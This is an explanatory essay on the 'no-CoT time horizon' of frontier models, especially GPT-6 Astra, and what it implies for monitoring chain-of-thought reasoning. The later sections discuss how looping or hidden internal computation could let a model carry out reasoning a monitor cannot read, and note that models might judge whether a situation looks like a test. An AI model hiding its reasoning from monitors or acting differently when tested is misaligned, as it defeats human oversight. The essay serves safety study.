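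Such failures can also disappear quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent when it had to answer without written reasoning. About five months later, Astra scored 55 percent under similar conditions. On a test of causal reasoning, the score rose from 44 to 100 percent. GPT-5.5's scores were accurate measurements of that model but would have been a poor guide to what neural networks can do in a single pass.

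A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence of inability if it persists after direct training on the task and across different prompts and training settings. The evidence is stronger still if a theorem with explicit numerical bounds covers the model's size and the input's length.

### Measuring models that must answer at once

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time human experts need. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR tests agents on more than a hundred software tasks and allows them to reason in writing and use tools.

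The *no-CoT time horizon* applies the same idea to models that must answer at once. It is the human working time of tasks that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning first. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, present the results of *Think Fast*, a paper they published with colleagues in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other areas. For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate, which can be written as

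odds of success = (H / t)^k

where *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *H* is the horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success declines with task length. At t = H the odds are even. If *k* is 0.5, a task four times as long as the horizon has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance of success.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Ward and colleagues extend, had earlier measured a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems. On the broader set of benchmarks, GPT-5.5 reached about 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. If this trend continued, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Horizons for agents that may reason in writing had doubled about twice as fast, because most of the progress since GPT-4 came from written reasoning.

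These numbers are rough. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Human solving times existed for only some of the benchmarks, so the researchers ran small trials for others and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Reasoning models may also underperform when a prompt forces them to answer immediately, so Ward and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound.

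A horizon in minutes also doesn't measure how many dependent steps a model can carry out. A person may spend three minutes on a long calculation, or on trying to remember a fact that a network might retrieve in a few layers. Ward and colleagues also tried to measure the reasoning in each problem by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. But the number of written tokens isn't a count of serial steps either, since a network can do some of the work in parallel.

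### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 follow-up to *Think Fast*, used 37 of the original benchmarks and concluded that Astra's horizon is probably around 15 to 40 minutes. At the old rate of progress, going from 3 minutes to that range would have taken two to four years.

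The estimate depends heavily on results that the researchers assumed. Astra got at least 98 percent right on ten benchmarks, so there were too few difficult tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a *k* of only 0.276. That curve predicts 35 percent success on tasks that take a person 25 hours, which is hard to believe. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

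The result changes with the number of imaginary benchmarks. If the shortest one has two-hour tasks, the median estimate is:

| Imaginary benchmarks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes |

A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that Astra might well solve about half of new two-to-four-hour tasks. The commenter suggested that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall with task length as the curve assumes, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

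That seems a fairer summary than 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers also calculated a horizon without imaginary benchmarks, by leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance didn't vary between questions. This gave 9 minutes, which is probably an underestimate because it excludes the tasks Astra does best, but is still above the forecast for 2028. The improvement is much more certain than its size in minutes, since Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

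### What Astra can and can't do at once

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (easier grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Computing a hash | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

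Astra's result on lookup chains is impressive, but a standard transformer can represent the computation. If each hop leads to another entry in the prompt, pointer doubling needs only five layers for ten hops. Small transformers had trouble learning even two hops, so the result mainly shows that training can find a solution. It doesn't show whether Astra uses pointer doubling or follows the chain one hop at a time.

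Astra has more trouble chaining facts from memory than chaining facts given in the prompt. In one set of tests, it had to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right when the question named the city, Belgrade. Accuracy was 70 percent when the question instead described Belgrade as the last national capital on the Danube going downstream, and 20 percent when Astra also had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace.

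Someone who knew all these facts could probably answer in less than two minutes. A horizon of half an hour therefore doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in half an hour, or even in two minutes.

KenKen and sudoku are difficult in another way. A person usually solves them by trying a number, following the consequences and going back if it doesn't fit. A model that answers immediately can't write down these attempts. It could in principle compare many possibilities in parallel, but Astra's low scores suggest that Astra does this poorly. We don't know whether more training would help.

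Filler tokens raised some of Astra's scores. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to *N* after each question. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Task | 10 filler tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Computing a hash | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |

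Older commercial models had gained nothing from filler tokens on standard benchmarks. The prompt also included a sentence about the filler, but that alone can't explain why the gain in mathematics grew from 2 to 12 points as the number of filler tokens increased. But on a 106-question benchmark of strategic reasoning, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

The gains in mathematics level off after 500 tokens. Filler adds hardly any serial steps, so the model may have run out of work to do in parallel. But the gains would also level off if the model had not learned to do more with the additional positions.

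### Why did Astra improve so much?

One possible cause is recurrent depth, or looping. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction to The Information's report that Astra uses it. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Their reply implies some looping, but OpenAI hasn't published a description of the architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

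Kahn reports that some outside experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Pachocki expects that monitoring written reasoning may become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

In tests of serial arithmetic, a model gets starting values for four variables and a list of updates, such as "b = b − d" and "c = d − b", and must immediately give the final value of one variable. The longest lists that Astra got right half the time were about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's.

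Part of this lead came from shortcuts. Whole-number division often produces small results, and multiplying by zero gives zero whatever came before, so a model can sometimes guess the final value without following every step. To make such guesses harder, new versions of the test used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All models did worse on them, but Astra still handled lists about three times as long as any other model tested.

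A twofold difference in depth is consistent with a threefold or sevenfold difference in list length. With pointer doubling, for example, five layers can follow up to 15 hops and ten layers up to 511. GPT-4 also probably used its layers inefficiently on this task, so better training could lengthen the lists without more depth. The tests do show that the depth of the computation graph is a poor measure of how much a model can work out without writing out intermediate steps.

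Looping could help with chains of facts even if it only doubles the depth. Suppose a network's early layers store where an airport's name comes from, but only its later layers identify the city. In a single run, the network identifies the city too late to look up the name's origin. If the layers run twice, all the stored facts are available again in the second run. This would explain why Astra can chain more facts than Sol, but so would training that stores important facts in several layers.

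Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better on newly invented questions. Outsiders can't separate the effect of looping from the effect of training, because that would require training two versions of Astra that differ only in whether they loop.

### Do hard tasks still require visible reasoning?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers must use written reasoning as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that people can normally understand this reasoning. If a dangerous plan is hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor that reads it has a chance of catching the plan. The argument relies on the limited depth of an ordinary transformer, which must pass any long enough chain of dependent steps through the written text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) accepts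 the claim but calls the opportunity to monitor fragile, because changes in training or architecture could end it.

The claim remains true of ordinary transformers if "difficult" means that a task takes many dependent steps. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many such steps it needs. Without writing anything out, Astra solves most of the competition mathematics problems but few of the KenKen puzzles, even though many of the puzzles take a person less time. Recurrent depth with certain kinds of shared cache would also undermine the argument, because the model could then pass results forward without writing them down.

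The theorem also doesn't establish at what point a model needs written reasoning in practice. The layers of a large model can represent much longer computations than current models carry out in one pass, so what a model needs to write down depends mostly on what it has learned. Better training can therefore move this threshold without changing the architecture. Korbak and colleagues predicted that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more internally. The results for Astra suggest this is happening faster than the trend in *Think Fast* implied.

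Models still do much better on many tasks when they write out their reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, Astra scores 55 percent without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports 95 percent with it, though the two tests may not have used the same questions. OpenAI says that Astra solves problems with fewer written steps than Sol but still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need.

In tests that gave Astra no incentive to hide anything, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less informative to a monitor than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter. The gap largely closed in most of the test environments when Astra wrote more. One would expect this if Astra has less need to write, but it may also be less inclined to write when it doesn't need to.

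Whether models' remaining need to write out their reasoning is enough for safety depends on how much reasoning a harmful action takes. Ward and colleagues thought three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

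One worry in the discussion of Astra's horizon is that an agent could repeat its hidden reasoning any number of times during a long task. In an ordinary transformer, these short pieces of reasoning wouldn't add up to one long hidden chain, because opaque serial depth hardly grows with the length of the text. To build on the final result of an earlier piece, the agent has to put that result into its text or its actions.
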